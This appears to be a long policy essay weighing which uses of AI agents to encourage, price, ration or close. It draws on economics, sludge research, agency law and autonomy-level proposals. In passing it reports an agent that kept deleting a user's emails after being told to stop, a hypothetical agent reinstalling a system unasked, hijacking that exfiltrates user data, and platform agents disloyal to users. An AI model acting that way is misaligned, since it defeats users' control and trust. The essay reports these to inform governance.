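# Which uses of AI agents to encourage, and which to keep costly or rare

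## What changes when software can act cheaply

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) and takes steps towards a goal someone has set, using ordinary tools such as a web browser, a folder of files, an email account or a bank card. A chatbot can explain how to dispute a gas bill, while an agent with the right tools can log in to the supplier's website, fill in the complaint form, attach the meter readings, submit it and check every morning for a reply.

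People have always complained about gas bills, and firms have long hired clerks or written scripts to do this sort of work in bulk. But filing a form or chasing a reply used to take up somebody's afternoon, and the people who designed many services relied on that, knowingly or not. Agents can now do these things with little human effort, so a hospital, a bank or a ministry has to decide which to welcome and which to hold back. Economists don't offer a general answer. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on agents in markets, expects cheaper searching, communicating and contracting, but also congestion and prices that buyers find harder to read. It leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, and the answer may well differ for each use.

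### Drafting a letter and sending it

A tenant whose landlord has kept £400 of her deposit might ask an agent to write a letter demanding the money back. So far the agent has only produced text. If the letter cites a law that doesn't exist or gets the dates of the tenancy wrong, she can fix it or decide not to send it, and the landlord never sees the mistake.

Now suppose the agent can also use her email account, and it sends the landlord the letter. He may respond to the legal demand by paying, calling a solicitor, or no longer answering her messages about the boiler, and she can't take the letter back. Sending is an action, meaning a step that changes something outside the agent, as paying, filing, deleting and ordering also do. The landlord is the recipient, the one who has to deal with what the agent does, and he never chose to use an agent.

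*Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, an April 2026 essay from United Nations University, says that "a chatbot can BE wrong, but an agent can DO something wrong." It gives a hypothetical example of how an agent might get there by small steps. The agent is told to find an old email, and when the search fails, it changes its script. The new script needs a missing component, so the agent installs one, which causes a conflict somewhere else, and it may end up reinstalling the whole system without asking anybody. The essay also recounts a reported case in which a security researcher at Meta gave her inbox to an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular agent program. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop.

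Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel, negotiate a bill and buy things. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and users choose whether it may send mail or only read it. Such a check is an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to agree before it acts.

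The distinction between drafting and sending is less clear than it looks, though, because drafting was often the harder part. A tenant who would never have worked out what to write can now get a decent letter in a minute and post it herself. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 recent surges in demand on public services that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. In almost all of them, people had a model write the text and then did the rest by hand. An institution that worries only about software submitting requests by itself will miss most of what has happened so far.

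### Why a lower cost brings out new requests

The action cost is the money, time, effort and skill that an action requires from whoever takes it, plus their risk of a penalty. Friction is any part of that cost that comes from difficulty or delay, whether or not anyone intended it. A nine-page form and the queue to hand it in are both friction. A court fee is part of the action cost but isn't friction.

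For dealings with government, Schmitz and colleagues divide these burdens into three kinds, following earlier work by the public administration scholars Moynihan, Herd and Harvey. Learning costs include finding out that a benefit exists and who qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, supporting documents and deadlines. Psychological costs include the stress of explaining a divorce to several officials in a row. Agents can reduce all three by checking the rules against a person's records, fetching and attaching documents, and handling follow-up calls.

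The basic model of what happens next is simple. A person acts when the benefit she expects exceeds the action cost. If a claim would pay *v*, her chance of winning is *p* and the action cost is *c*, she files when

*p* × *v* > *c*.

When *c* falls, people for whom the claim wasn't worth the trouble begin to file.

Suppose that 10,000 passengers could each claim money back from a railway, and that the value of a claim to them, after allowing for the chance of losing, is spread evenly from £0 to £100. Filing takes an evening and a trip to the post office, a cost each passenger puts at £60, so only the 4,000 whose claims are worth more than that file. If agents cut the cost to £5, 9,500 people file. In general, each pound off the cost leads to another 100 claims. The extra 5,500 people already had claims worth between £5 and £60 to them, so the increase doesn't mean that passengers have become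 more quarrelsome.

The 5,500 extra claims may all be valid. If the trains really were cancelled and everyone who filed has a right to a refund, then the effort of filing did harm, because it let the railway keep the money of everyone who couldn't spare an evening. Making it easier to file is then clearly an improvement. But somebody has to open, check and answer 5,500 more claims, and the people filing them don't pay for that work. It is an external cost, meaning the part of an action's cost that falls on someone other than the person who ordered it.

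By rough estimate, the new claimants expect £32.50 each on average and spend £5, so each comes out £27.50 ahead. The extra claims look worthwhile on their own if the railway spends £10 processing each one, but not if it spends £40. However, the 4,000 people who would have filed anyway now save £55 each, or £220,000 in total. With that saving included, the change is worthwhile as long as each extra claim costs less than £67.50 to process.

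This arithmetic assumes that the £60 was real time and effort, and it counts every pound refunded to a passenger as a gain. The second assumption is shaky because a refund only moves money from the railway to the passenger. The case for the extra claims then rests on whether the passengers have a right to the money. The action cost didn't test for that, since it kept out a passenger with an honest £20 claim and let in a practised cheat with a bogus £90 one. It probably also kept out people who find forms hard, because in practice the paperwork takes them more time and effort.

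Individuals don't calculate like this either. Schmitz and colleagues point out that people rarely do what would be best for them financially, partly because of stigma. They think the model still often describes a whole population well, and the older evidence they cite supports this. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, and online registration has consistently increased voter enrolment. But those were fairly modest conveniences, and we can't infer from them how people will respond when the cost falls by 90%.

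Two further simplifications make the example too mild. First, it holds *p* fixed, but agents can raise *p* as well as lower *c*, because a claim with better arguments and all its evidence attached is more likely to succeed. Second, it gives each person one claim, but a person with an agent can file fifty, and a company that takes a cut of the winnings has a strong incentive to file thousands. Claims management companies were using templates to do this for delayed flights long before AI agents were available. Such volumes already put considerable strain on some courts and public offices.

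### Five treatments, and who can apply them

Anyone who sets the rules for a use of agents has roughly five options. The railway example illustrates them, starting after agents have cut the cost of a claim to £5.

- Encourage: take steps to get more of the use. The railway opens a channel for agents and fills in the journey details itself. The cost falls to almost nothing and nearly all 10,000 people claim.
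- Leave alone: add no special rule, and let ordinary law and habit do their work. The railway gets its 9,500 claims and copes.
- Make costly: put back a price, in money or time or effort, that anyone willing to bear it may pay. A £25 fee brings the cost to £30, and 7,000 people file.
- Keep rare: limit how often the action happens, or who may take it, whatever the others would pay. With a quota of 4,000 claims, 5,500 people who want to file can't.
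- Close to agents: let only a person take the action. If the rule holds, filing costs £60 again and 4,000 people file.

The quota and the closed door both leave the railway with 4,000 claims, but from different people. Under the closed door, the claims come from passengers who expect more than £60. Under a first-come, first-served quota, they come from whoever was quickest, which may mean whoever had the fastest agent. The closed-door result also depends heavily on the rule holding. A passenger can have a model write her claim at home and then type it in herself, which would cost her somewhere between £5 and £60, and the railway will struggle to tell that she used one.

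The choice to encourage or restrict applies to a particular use of an agent, and one agent may have many uses. A bank can sensibly encourage its engineers to have an agent write test code and forbid the same agent to move customers' money.

Four parties can apply these treatments. The developer builds the agent, and can leave out a capability or require approval for its use, as Meta has done with Muse. The deployer, usually a firm or a public body, puts the agent to work, but a person who connects Muse to her Gmail account and allows it only to read also acts as a deployer. The recipient can charge, cap or refuse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes services preparing for a flood of persistent agents seeking tickets and the like, and mentions the restaurant booking service Resy in that connection. Recipients bear much of the burden that agents impose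 on third parties, and have little say in how anyone builds or instructs the agents that reach them.

The state can impose any of the five treatments by law. It can also decide who is responsible for what an agent does, which changes the action cost through the risk of a penalty. The British regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications did something of this kind in a joint statement on 30 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), they made clear that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it.

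### How far use has gone by late 2026

The most complete data on what organisations do with agents cover only UK financial services. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, reports on a survey of banks, insurers and investment firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year.

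Most of that use supports decisions that people make and carry out, and 80% of the firms reported agents in decision support. But agents in British finance already do more than advise. Nearly half of the firms (46%) had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. A firm can appear in more than one of these groups.

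Productivity and coding agents were the most common. Agents handled automated communication with customers at 16% of the firms, or 34% with planned deployments included. At most 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Banks seem to have chosen on their own to hold back where a mistake would affect a customer's account. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The survey supports this for routine work, but the move has hardly begun for payments.

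These figures describe only the firms that took part, as Legal 500 warns, not the whole sector. The biggest firms also dominate the wider survey. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported. Definitions matter even more. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of firms, compared with the Bank's 2% with broad autonomy. The two groups of firms differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how each survey defines autonomy. An agent that pays invoices below a fixed sum could count as autonomous in one survey and as rule-bound in the other. A figure for "autonomy" is of little use to decision-makers unless they know which actions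 the agents take and who checks those actions beforehand.

Muse has had the fastest recorded growth among the public. *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews* (The Business Times) reports 902,000 downloads in the first six days, an estimate from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the firm's estimate passed 10 million in the United States within 40 days of launch. Meta advertised the app heavily, and seven-day retention among American users was 30%, so the number of regular users may be nearer three million than ten. But app downloads don't include people who use Muse inside WhatsApp. They also don't measure how many actions Muse takes, such as sending emails, and many people may have tried it and then abandoned it.

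What people ask for is harder to measure than how many have the app. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate by Iscenko and colleagues that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help dealing with government. Most of those will be for an explanation or a draft, with a person still doing the filing. Muse can do the filing too. It is free within limits, and subscriptions for heavier use cost $20 or $100 a month. Within those limits, an extra request costs the user no money.

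## Six questions for sorting uses of agents

For some uses it does no harm that another request is free to the user, and for others it does. Six questions help to tell them apart, and so to choose among the five treatments:

1. Who bears the cost of one more action?
2. What was the old cost doing? It may have done nothing useful, or it may have rationed something scarce, shown sincerity, deterred abuse or given people time to think.
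3. Can anyone undo the action, how fast and at whose expense?
4. What is the maximum loss, and would many agents fail in the same way at once?
5. Can the recipient's capacity grow as fast as the requests?
6. Does it matter that a person does it?

This procedure is the report's own synthesis and has no track record as a whole. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have written more about the question of the old cost than about the other five, and they disagree about how much friction is worth keeping. The answers give a provisional verdict that better evidence can overturn.

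### Who bears the cost of one more action?

A publisher that has an agent send 10,000 pages to a paid translation service pays for each one. It will stop when the next page isn't worth the price, so nobody else needs to make a rule. A diner who has an agent book tables at ten restaurants for Saturday, so that he can choose on the night, pays nothing for the bookings, and nine restaurants turn other customers away. The bookings need a price or a limit because the diner has no reason to hold back.

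The question should be about the effect of one more action, because totals can mislead. A council's website may cost a lot to run, but showing one more resident the bin collection dates costs almost nothing. An agent can look up those dates every morning without doing harm, but if it requested a pest inspection every morning, it would take up an inspector's time.

Rule-makers can sometimes give people a reason of their own to avoid harming others. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) explains that speed bumps do this. A driver may give little thought to the risk to pedestrians, but he slows down to protect his suspension.

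An external cost is a weaker objection when the recipient caused it. A railway that cancels trains has to process refunds, and it can't reasonably complain that too many passengers now know how to claim them.

### What was the old cost doing?

Agents remove friction whether or not anything depended on it. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says friction is bad by default, since paperwork and phone calls waste time and lead people to put off things they ought to do, but he thinks some systems rely on it. He ranks activities on a scale from automatic or subsidised, through easy and then legal but annoying, to crimes the whole world would mobilise to stop and things that are physically impossible. He argues that current AI mostly makes annoying tasks easy or nearly automatic. Any system that depended on the annoyance then has to change.

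The annoyance often rationed something scarce. An employer has only so many hours to read applications, and charging candidates a fee would look terrible, so the tedium of applying has kept the numbers down instead. Effort can also show sincerity. People like a handwritten thank-you note because somebody took the trouble to write it, which they can't infer from a note an agent wrote. And effort deters abuse. A shop can take back faulty kettles with few questions as long as returning one is enough of a nuisance that hardly anyone does it dishonestly. It won't be able to keep that policy if agents return goods in bulk and lie about the reason.

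Delay can give people time to think, the function that most interests Frischmann. In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, a Speculative Friction interview, he describes slowing things down as a way to let people notice other options and consider consequences. Someone who decides at midnight to resign has until morning to reconsider if she must hand in the letter herself, but an agent may get it to her boss within minutes.

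Mowshowitz adds that the relative difficulty of the options is often what matters. If agents make it easy to sue a neighbour while mediation still takes three phone calls, more disputes will end in lawsuits even if nobody prefers going to court.

His main historical example is sports betting in the United States, which went from annoying to easy and then spread everywhere. He considers the evidence that this was a mistake very strong, but the essay gives no figures for it, or for its claims about job applications and lawsuits, so it is more useful as a list of things to check than as proof. He also warns that people can be slow to exploit a system that has become easy to abuse, and then adapt quickly. Little abuse in the first year is therefore weak evidence that a service will cope.

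### How useful friction works

Friction works as a filter only if it hinders unwanted requests more than wanted ones. Ohm and Frankle (2018), in *Desirable Inefficiency*, study computer systems that designers slowed down on purpose. They distinguish a basic problem, where success can be determined mechanically, from an enhanced problem, where someone has to use judgement to say what success is. Delivering an email is a basic problem, because either all the data arrived or it didn't. Blocking spam is an enhanced problem, because one person may want a special offer that another considers spam. They call a system desirably inefficient when it solves the basic problem less efficiently than it could, so that it also addresses the enhanced problem.

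The iPhone's passcode lock makes people wait longer after each wrong code. An owner usually gets the code right after a slip or two and loses a few seconds, while a thief who has to guess systematically gets nowhere. In the 1990s, computer scientists proposed a similar defense against spam, in which the sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle for every email. If a puzzle takes one second, somebody who sends 50 emails a day uses 50 seconds of computer time, while a spammer who sends ten million needs about 116 days. Ohm and Frankle accept that such filters always slow down some of the wrong people. However, designers can adjust the delay and watch the results.

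Most of the obstacles that agents now remove never worked this well. Nobody designed the tedium of job applications to separate keen candidates from careless ones, and it probably put off plenty of keen people who were short of time. Tedium also doesn't deter agents, whereas a delay built into a phone still holds them up. The people who gain most from removing the tedium are those who apply in bulk.

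Frischmann and Benesch treat friction only as a means. They suggest comparing frictions by the kind of burden each imposes, how people respond, how the design produces the burden, what it is for, when it applies and who decides. Speed bumps serve their purpose well, since research in many countries has found that they reduce speeds and pedestrian injuries. But they also delay ambulances and jolt cyclists who weren't speeding.

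They contrast the speed bump with a police checkpoint for drunk drivers. A bump lets through anyone willing to put up with it, while a checkpoint lets through only drivers who can show they are sober. This distinction helps in deciding what should replace an obstacle that an agent has removed. If the obstacle worked like a bump, charging a price may do the same job. If it worked like a checkpoint, the recipient needs another way to check who qualifies.

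### The case that most friction is waste

In *Sludge Audits*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) defines "sludge" as "excessive or unjustified frictions" that take people's time or money and may frustrate or humiliate them. *Sludge and Ordeals* (Sunstein, 2018) reports that the United States government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on Americans in 2015, about 30 hours per resident. Sunstein considers many of those hours, but not all, to be sludge.

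Sunstein accepts that friction can keep out people who don't qualify, protect privacy, direct benefits to those who most need them and give officials useful information. But he finds these defences of friction "far more attractive in principle than in practice". So he and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how often friction has these benefits.

Research on administrative burden, meaning what people go through to use public services, supports Sunstein's side. In *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, Herd and Moynihan (2025) conclude that these burdens can substantially limit eligible people's access to public programmes. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, describe them as both a source and a consequence of inequality. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published that work, says that governments deliberately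 construct some burdens to limit claims, and that burdens fall most heavily on marginalised groups.

People in greater need often find it harder to apply for help. This is a serious problem for the idea that effort directs help to those who need it most, which assumes that they will put up with more to get it. Suppose a grant is worth £100 to a woman with arthritis and no car, and £50 to a healthy man who lives next to the office. If pain and taxi fares make applying a £120 burden for her, and it is a £20 burden for him, he applies and she doesn't, even though the grant is worth more to her.

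*Optimal Sludge* (Sunstein and Gosset, 2020) frames the trade-off by comparing the ineligible and eligible people whom an eligibility requirement screens out. If a form stops 100 people who don't qualify and 900 who do, keeping it makes sense only if one wrong payment is more than nine times as bad as one wrongful refusal. An office that counts only the fraud it has prevented will overlook the 900 eligible people it turned away.

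Mowshowitz and the sludge critics mostly have different activities in mind. His best examples of useful friction are job applications, shop returns and betting, where people compete for somebody's attention or may harm themselves. The critics write mainly about benefits, licences and rights, where the state has already decided that applicants who qualify should get what they apply for. Both could be right about their own cases. The most useful question about any particular friction is who gave up because of it. If they were mostly people with a good claim, the friction was wasteful, and an agent that removes it helps them. If nobody kept records, the decision may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

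### Can anyone undo the action?

Suppose a patient's agent moves her hospital appointment from Tuesday to Friday by mistake. If the hospital holds the old slot for an hour, she can undo the change with a click. If it gives the slot away at once, she may wait another four months. Agents should therefore be free to move appointments at the first hospital but need the patient's approval at the second. The second hospital could remove that need by holding slots for longer.

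How quickly an action can be undone matters, and so does the burden of undoing it. A reversal that takes a week is no help if a thief withdraws the payment within an hour. A firm whose agent emails the wrong price to 40,000 customers can send a correction quite cheaply. But if each customer spends one minute working out which email to believe, they lose about 670 hours in total, and the firm doesn't compensate them.

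### How much could go wrong at once?

An agent's maximum loss is the worst damage it could do with the permissions it holds, whatever its instructions. An agent that buys printer ink with a prepaid card holding £200 can lose at most £200, but if it has access to a current account holding £30,000, it can lose all of that. A record of buying the right ink 999 times makes a loss less likely but doesn't reduce the maximum. With the prepaid card, this use doesn't need to be restricted.

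Many copies of one agent can also fail together. Suppose that 1,000 clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule, and that their mistakes are independent. About ten will get it wrong, and practically never more than 30. If 1,000 copies of one agent replace them and all read the rule the same way, the average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all do. An office that can correct 30 bad cases may be unable to correct 1,000. Real agents fall between these extremes because their instructions and records differ.

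An action that looks harmless when one person takes it can do damage when many people's agents take it at once. A saver whose agent moves her money after a bad headline about her bank does no damage, but if a million savers use the same agent and it reacts within the same minute, the bank may run out of cash.

### Can the recipient keep up?

In many countries people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, and agents make these requests easy to send. A company with a download button can answer ten times as many requests with almost no extra work, so agents can ask as often as they like. At another company, a clerk may have to read through old emails and black out other people's names, so that company may need to limit how often each person asks.

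Even a modest excess builds a large backlog. An office that can decide 1,000 applications a week and receives 1,200 will have 10,400 waiting after a year, which is more than ten weeks' work. Recipients can use agents too, and sometimes that will be enough. Mowshowitz expects this to help defendants answer lawsuits but thinks it is a highly incomplete solution. People can also adopt an agent much faster than an office can train staff or a court can appoint judges, as the speed of Muse downloads in America shows.

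### Does it matter that a person does it?

A student can sensibly let an agent enrol her in a history course. If the agent also writes her essays, she gets the marks without learning any history. Mowshowitz expects schools to be among the first institutions to break because the purpose of schoolwork is the effort students put into it.

Consent is a harder case. Frischmann and Benesch complain that clicking "I agree" has already made a mockery of contracts, which are supposed to rest on a real choice. An agent could help by reading the terms and telling its user which ones are unusual, and Frischmann suggests in the interview that a chatbot could translate the legal language. But if the agent also clicks the button, nobody has chosen anything, which matters a lot for an operation or a mortgage but hardly at all for a library card.

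The management scholar Michael Schrage argues, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that every decision people delegate affects which kinds of judgement they keep practising. His example is a finance chief with seventeen open decisions at midnight, who tells an agent to clear the queue so that she can go home. The agent does what she asks, although she might have wanted to challenge some of those decisions in the morning. In a proposal that is still theoretical, Schrage suggests a written charter that lists what an agent may decide alone and what it must refer to a person. He would also add a holding stage where someone can review a decision and the reasons for it before the agent acts.

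Institutions can also abuse this question. A book by Herd and Moynihan counts in-person interviews among administrative burdens, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Anyone who requires a claimant to appear in person should be able to explain what her presence adds.

### Eight uses, sorted

The verdicts below assume ordinary circumstances and no special safeguards.

| Use | Starting verdict | Main reason |
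|---|---|---|
| Claiming an unclaimed benefit | Encourage | The claimant has a right to the money, and the paperwork often keeps out people who qualify. |
| Switching energy supplier | Encourage | Suppliers can handle it by computer, and the household can switch again. |
| Repairing one's own software | Leave alone | The owner bears the loss and can restore a backup. |
| Sending job applications | Make costly | Employers have limited time to read, and effort was a sign of interest. |
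| Filing lawsuits | Make costly | Every claim takes up a defendant's time and a court's, whether or not it is sound. |
| Probing strangers' systems | Keep rare | A probe can damage a system whose owner never agreed to the risk. |
| Tracking a named person | Keep rare | The effort of following someone was much of that person's protection. |
| Ordering synthetic DNA | Close to agents | Most orders are harmless, but the worst could help to start an outbreak. |

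Repairing software and probing a stranger's system can involve the same technical work, which is finding a flaw and testing whether it is real. An owner who has an agent test her own program has chosen the risk of a crash and can deal with one. But if the test crashes a hospital's booking system, the hospital is harmed by someone else's curiosity. The test would be judged differently if the hospital had given permission.

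There is little evidence for the verdict on job applications. Mowshowitz says AI-assisted applications have already made public job portals useless in the software industry, which fits the theory, but he gives no numbers. An employer who still receives only twelve applications for each post has no reason to make applying harder.

Making tracking slower or harder can protect people without a ban. Ohm and Frankle suggest putting a one-hour delay on face recognition services, so that a predator in a playground couldn't learn a child's name in time to win her trust. They argue that regulators could lengthen or shorten the delay as they learn more. A one-hour delay wouldn't stop a stalker who is willing to wait.

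Adjusting a rule as one learns also requires that people can recover from the first mistake. A regulator who makes job applications too easy can correct this next year, but after an outbreak it is too late to correct a rule on DNA orders. A large and permanent loss should therefore outweigh any number of small conveniences, while the answers to most of the other questions can be traded against each other.

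### When the answers conflict

The old cost of bringing a small lawsuit did real harm, but courts can't keep up without it. Suppose a court decides 5,000 small claims a year, and agents bring it 3,000 more, of which 2,000 are sound. The people with those 2,000 claims couldn't afford to pursue them before, which is a strong reason to let them sue now. But the court can't add judges quickly, and defendants also have to answer the 1,000 bad claims. If the court accepts everything, after a year it will have a backlog of over seven months' work, and people with sound claims will wait as long as everyone else.

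The court should distinguish claims by volume rather than make filing hard again for everyone, which would shorten the queue by shutting out people the court exists to serve. A tenant who sues once over her deposit takes up one hearing and may have no other remedy, while a company that files 500 claims takes up 500 hearings and can afford to pay for them. So the court should leave single claims alone and make bulk filing expensive. This only works if bulk filers account for much of the increase. If nearly all the new claims come from people suing once, the state has to pay for more judges or accept the delay.

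Benefit claims raise a different conflict, because the use deserves encouragement but a shared mistake could be very expensive. Suppose 50,000 people use the same agent to claim a benefit, and 15,000 of them would never have claimed without it. At £1,500 each, those 15,000 gain £22.5 million a year. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the agent misreads a rule on savings and each of the 50,000 receives £400 too much. The overpayments would total £20 million, which makes the expected cost £1 million.

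On these figures the gain is far larger than the expected loss. But the expected loss is an average, and in the bad outcome tens of thousands of poor households would have to repay money they have already spent. The benefits office can keep nearly all of the gain and avoid most of that risk by checking the first 500 claims from each new version of the agent before paying any more. If the office catches the mistake in those claims, the overpayment is at most £200,000.

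## Who must prove the case when the answers are uncertain

The benefits office in the example could weigh a gain against a loss because it knew the agent had a 5% chance of misreading the rule. A real office rarely has such a figure before it lets agents file claims, and may only be able to get one by letting them file. Until then it needs a default, which determines who has to produce the evidence. If agents may file unless someone shows harm, the office has to look for overpayments. If they may not file until someone shows they are safe, the developer has to run trials, and people who would have claimed with an agent's help go without the money in the meantime.

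Three defaults have serious defenders. The first permits a use and makes someone pay for any harm afterwards. The second limits how far agents may act on their own, whatever the use. The third lets AI advise but leaves decisions to people. Defenders mostly argue for their default as a general rule, but an institution can adopt different defaults for different uses.

### Permit the use and make someone pay for harm

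The case for permission starts with things people would do if doing them took less effort. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, expect agents to take on jobs nobody would otherwise have attempted, because an agent can keep trying after failures at very little extra cost. They also expect agents to protect people from bad contracts. Many customers, for example, choose a phone plan that doesn't suit how they use their phones, and the company profits from the mismatch. Nobody can list all such gains beforehand, so a rule requiring proof of benefit will block some uses whose value would become clear only after people tried them.

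People can also set the standard for safety unreasonably high. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, points out that researchers tend to compare agents with a nearly all-knowing ideal instead of the people they would replace. An agent that gets 3% of benefit forms wrong would still reduce errors if claimants get 8% wrong by themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue for putting more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, and less into restricting access to the technology.

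Agency law, which governs people such as estate agents who act on behalf of others, offers some guidance on who should pay for harm caused by an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it as a model without claiming that software is legally an agent. The prevailing legal view is that a program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

Much of agency law deals with gaps in instructions. Kolt borrows the example of an AI agent that has a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify which goods the agent may sell or how it may market them. A human agent in that position must reasonably infer what the client wants, and sometimes has to ask. He also owes the client loyalty, so he can't help the other side or use the client's secrets for his own purposes. He normally can't hand the work to someone else without the client's consent, except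 in an emergency when he can't reach the client.

An AI agent can fail a loyalty test without having selfish motives. Shahidi and colleagues use the term "bowling-shoe agent" for an agent that a platform lends to its customers, as a bowling alley lends shoes. Such an agent may work very well on that platform, but it may also steer customers towards whatever the platform wants to sell.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest will work on software. A commission gives an estate agent a reason to get a good price, but Kolt quotes two other scholars who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Many of an AI agent's failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus can't fix. Designers could try to give the agent its own financial interest, but that would create the kind of conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

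A person can't supervise an AI agent that takes thousands of actions a minute, and if she had to check every one there would be little point in delegating. A second AI system could watch the first, but it could fail in the same ways. Fines and prison don't deter software, and switching an agent off may be expensive once a business depends on it.

These doubts are mostly about disciplining the agent itself. The firms that build and deploy agents do care about money, so making them pay can still make them careful. The law then needs a rule for which firm pays. If liability fell on whoever controlled the agent, a deployer could escape it by not supervising the agent. Kolt suggests looking instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He would also adapt the rule that makes people liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising those who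 act for them. Under such a rule, a travel company that let an agent buy non-refundable tickets with no spending limit could be liable for not setting one, whatever the agent's reason for buying the tickets.

Agency law normally limits liability to harm that someone could have foreseen. Kolt questions whether this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. The doubt is reasonable, because excusing all unforeseeable harm would excuse many of the cases people worry about most. It seems fair to hold specialised agents to a higher standard of care, and to expect more of an agent built for tax returns than of a general one. But rich developers might then leave specialised agents to smaller firms that build them worse.

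Smaller firms may also be unable to pay for the harm their agents cause. Suppose a developer has £1 million in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance of causing £50 million of harm. The developer can't lose more than £1 million, so its own expected loss is only £10,000. It won't buy a £100,000 safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent £500,000 of expected harm. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

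### Limit autonomy whatever the use

If nobody can reliably foresee, supervise or pay for what agents do, it may be better to limit how much they do on their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems on five levels by how much control the model has. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths through the program; at the third, which tool to use and how; and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They call this level full autonomy and think nobody should build it. They see a better balance of risks and benefits in systems that leave people some control.

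Their main claim is that risk rises as people give up more control. They examined 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, using research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. If a model takes twenty steps, a mistake in the first can affect the other nineteen, while a model that answers a single question can only get that one answer wrong. They also worry about hijacking, in which an outsider instructs the agent to send out its user's confidential information.

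Mitchell and colleagues' clearest reason for opposing only the top level of autonomy is security. At the four lower levels, developers decide what code an agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, an agent writes its own code and might create a breach that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues accept that some benefits, including help and efficiency, can also grow with autonomy, but they find no clear benefit in making agents fully autonomous.

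Their ranking is a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do, because it leaves out what the agent can access. An agent that writes and runs code on a spare laptop with no internet connection ranks at the top level, even though it can at most ruin the laptop. An agent that can only choose among approved tools ranks lower, but it could empty a bank account if one of those tools makes transfers.

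It is also unclear which agents the paper would rule out. Its text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels mentions only a model that creates and executes new code. The table's definition would rule out ordinary coding agents, which are among the most common agents in British finance. The text's definition would allow a coding agent confined to a sealed test system, provided the seal holds.

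They could reply that such an agent might get around a seal. A rule based on access requires somebody to think of every route from the laptop to something valuable, while a general limit on autonomy requires less foresight. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

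The false alarm is a strong argument for having a person check before anyone launches a missile, but it has much less bearing on whether an agent may reorganise backed-up holiday photographs. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect more risk at higher levels, but they didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so they can't tell a regulator how much the risk increases.

### Can anyone measure agency well enough to cap it?

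Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, aim to provide that sort of measurement. They separate agency from intelligence, so that a hospital could use a very capable system while keeping its agency low. They divide agency into three dimensions, which can be illustrated by an agent that has to find a plumber. Preference rigidity is how consistently the agent sticks to the same preferences across tasks, such as always choosing the cheapest option. Independent operation is how far it gets without asking, for example by working out the address from old emails. Goal persistence is how determinedly it keeps looking after several plumbers have said no.

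They propose to read these traits from inside the model. As a language model works, it turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a simple statistical tool, called a linear probe, to find a direction in those numbers that goes with a trait. The position along that direction gives a score, and pushing the numbers along it should change the behaviour:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, *v* is the direction for, say, persistence, and *α* is the strength of the push. The system adjusts *α* until a second probe gives the desired score on a scale from −1 to 1. Earlier researchers used this method to read and change how a chatbot represents its user's age, gender, education and social class.

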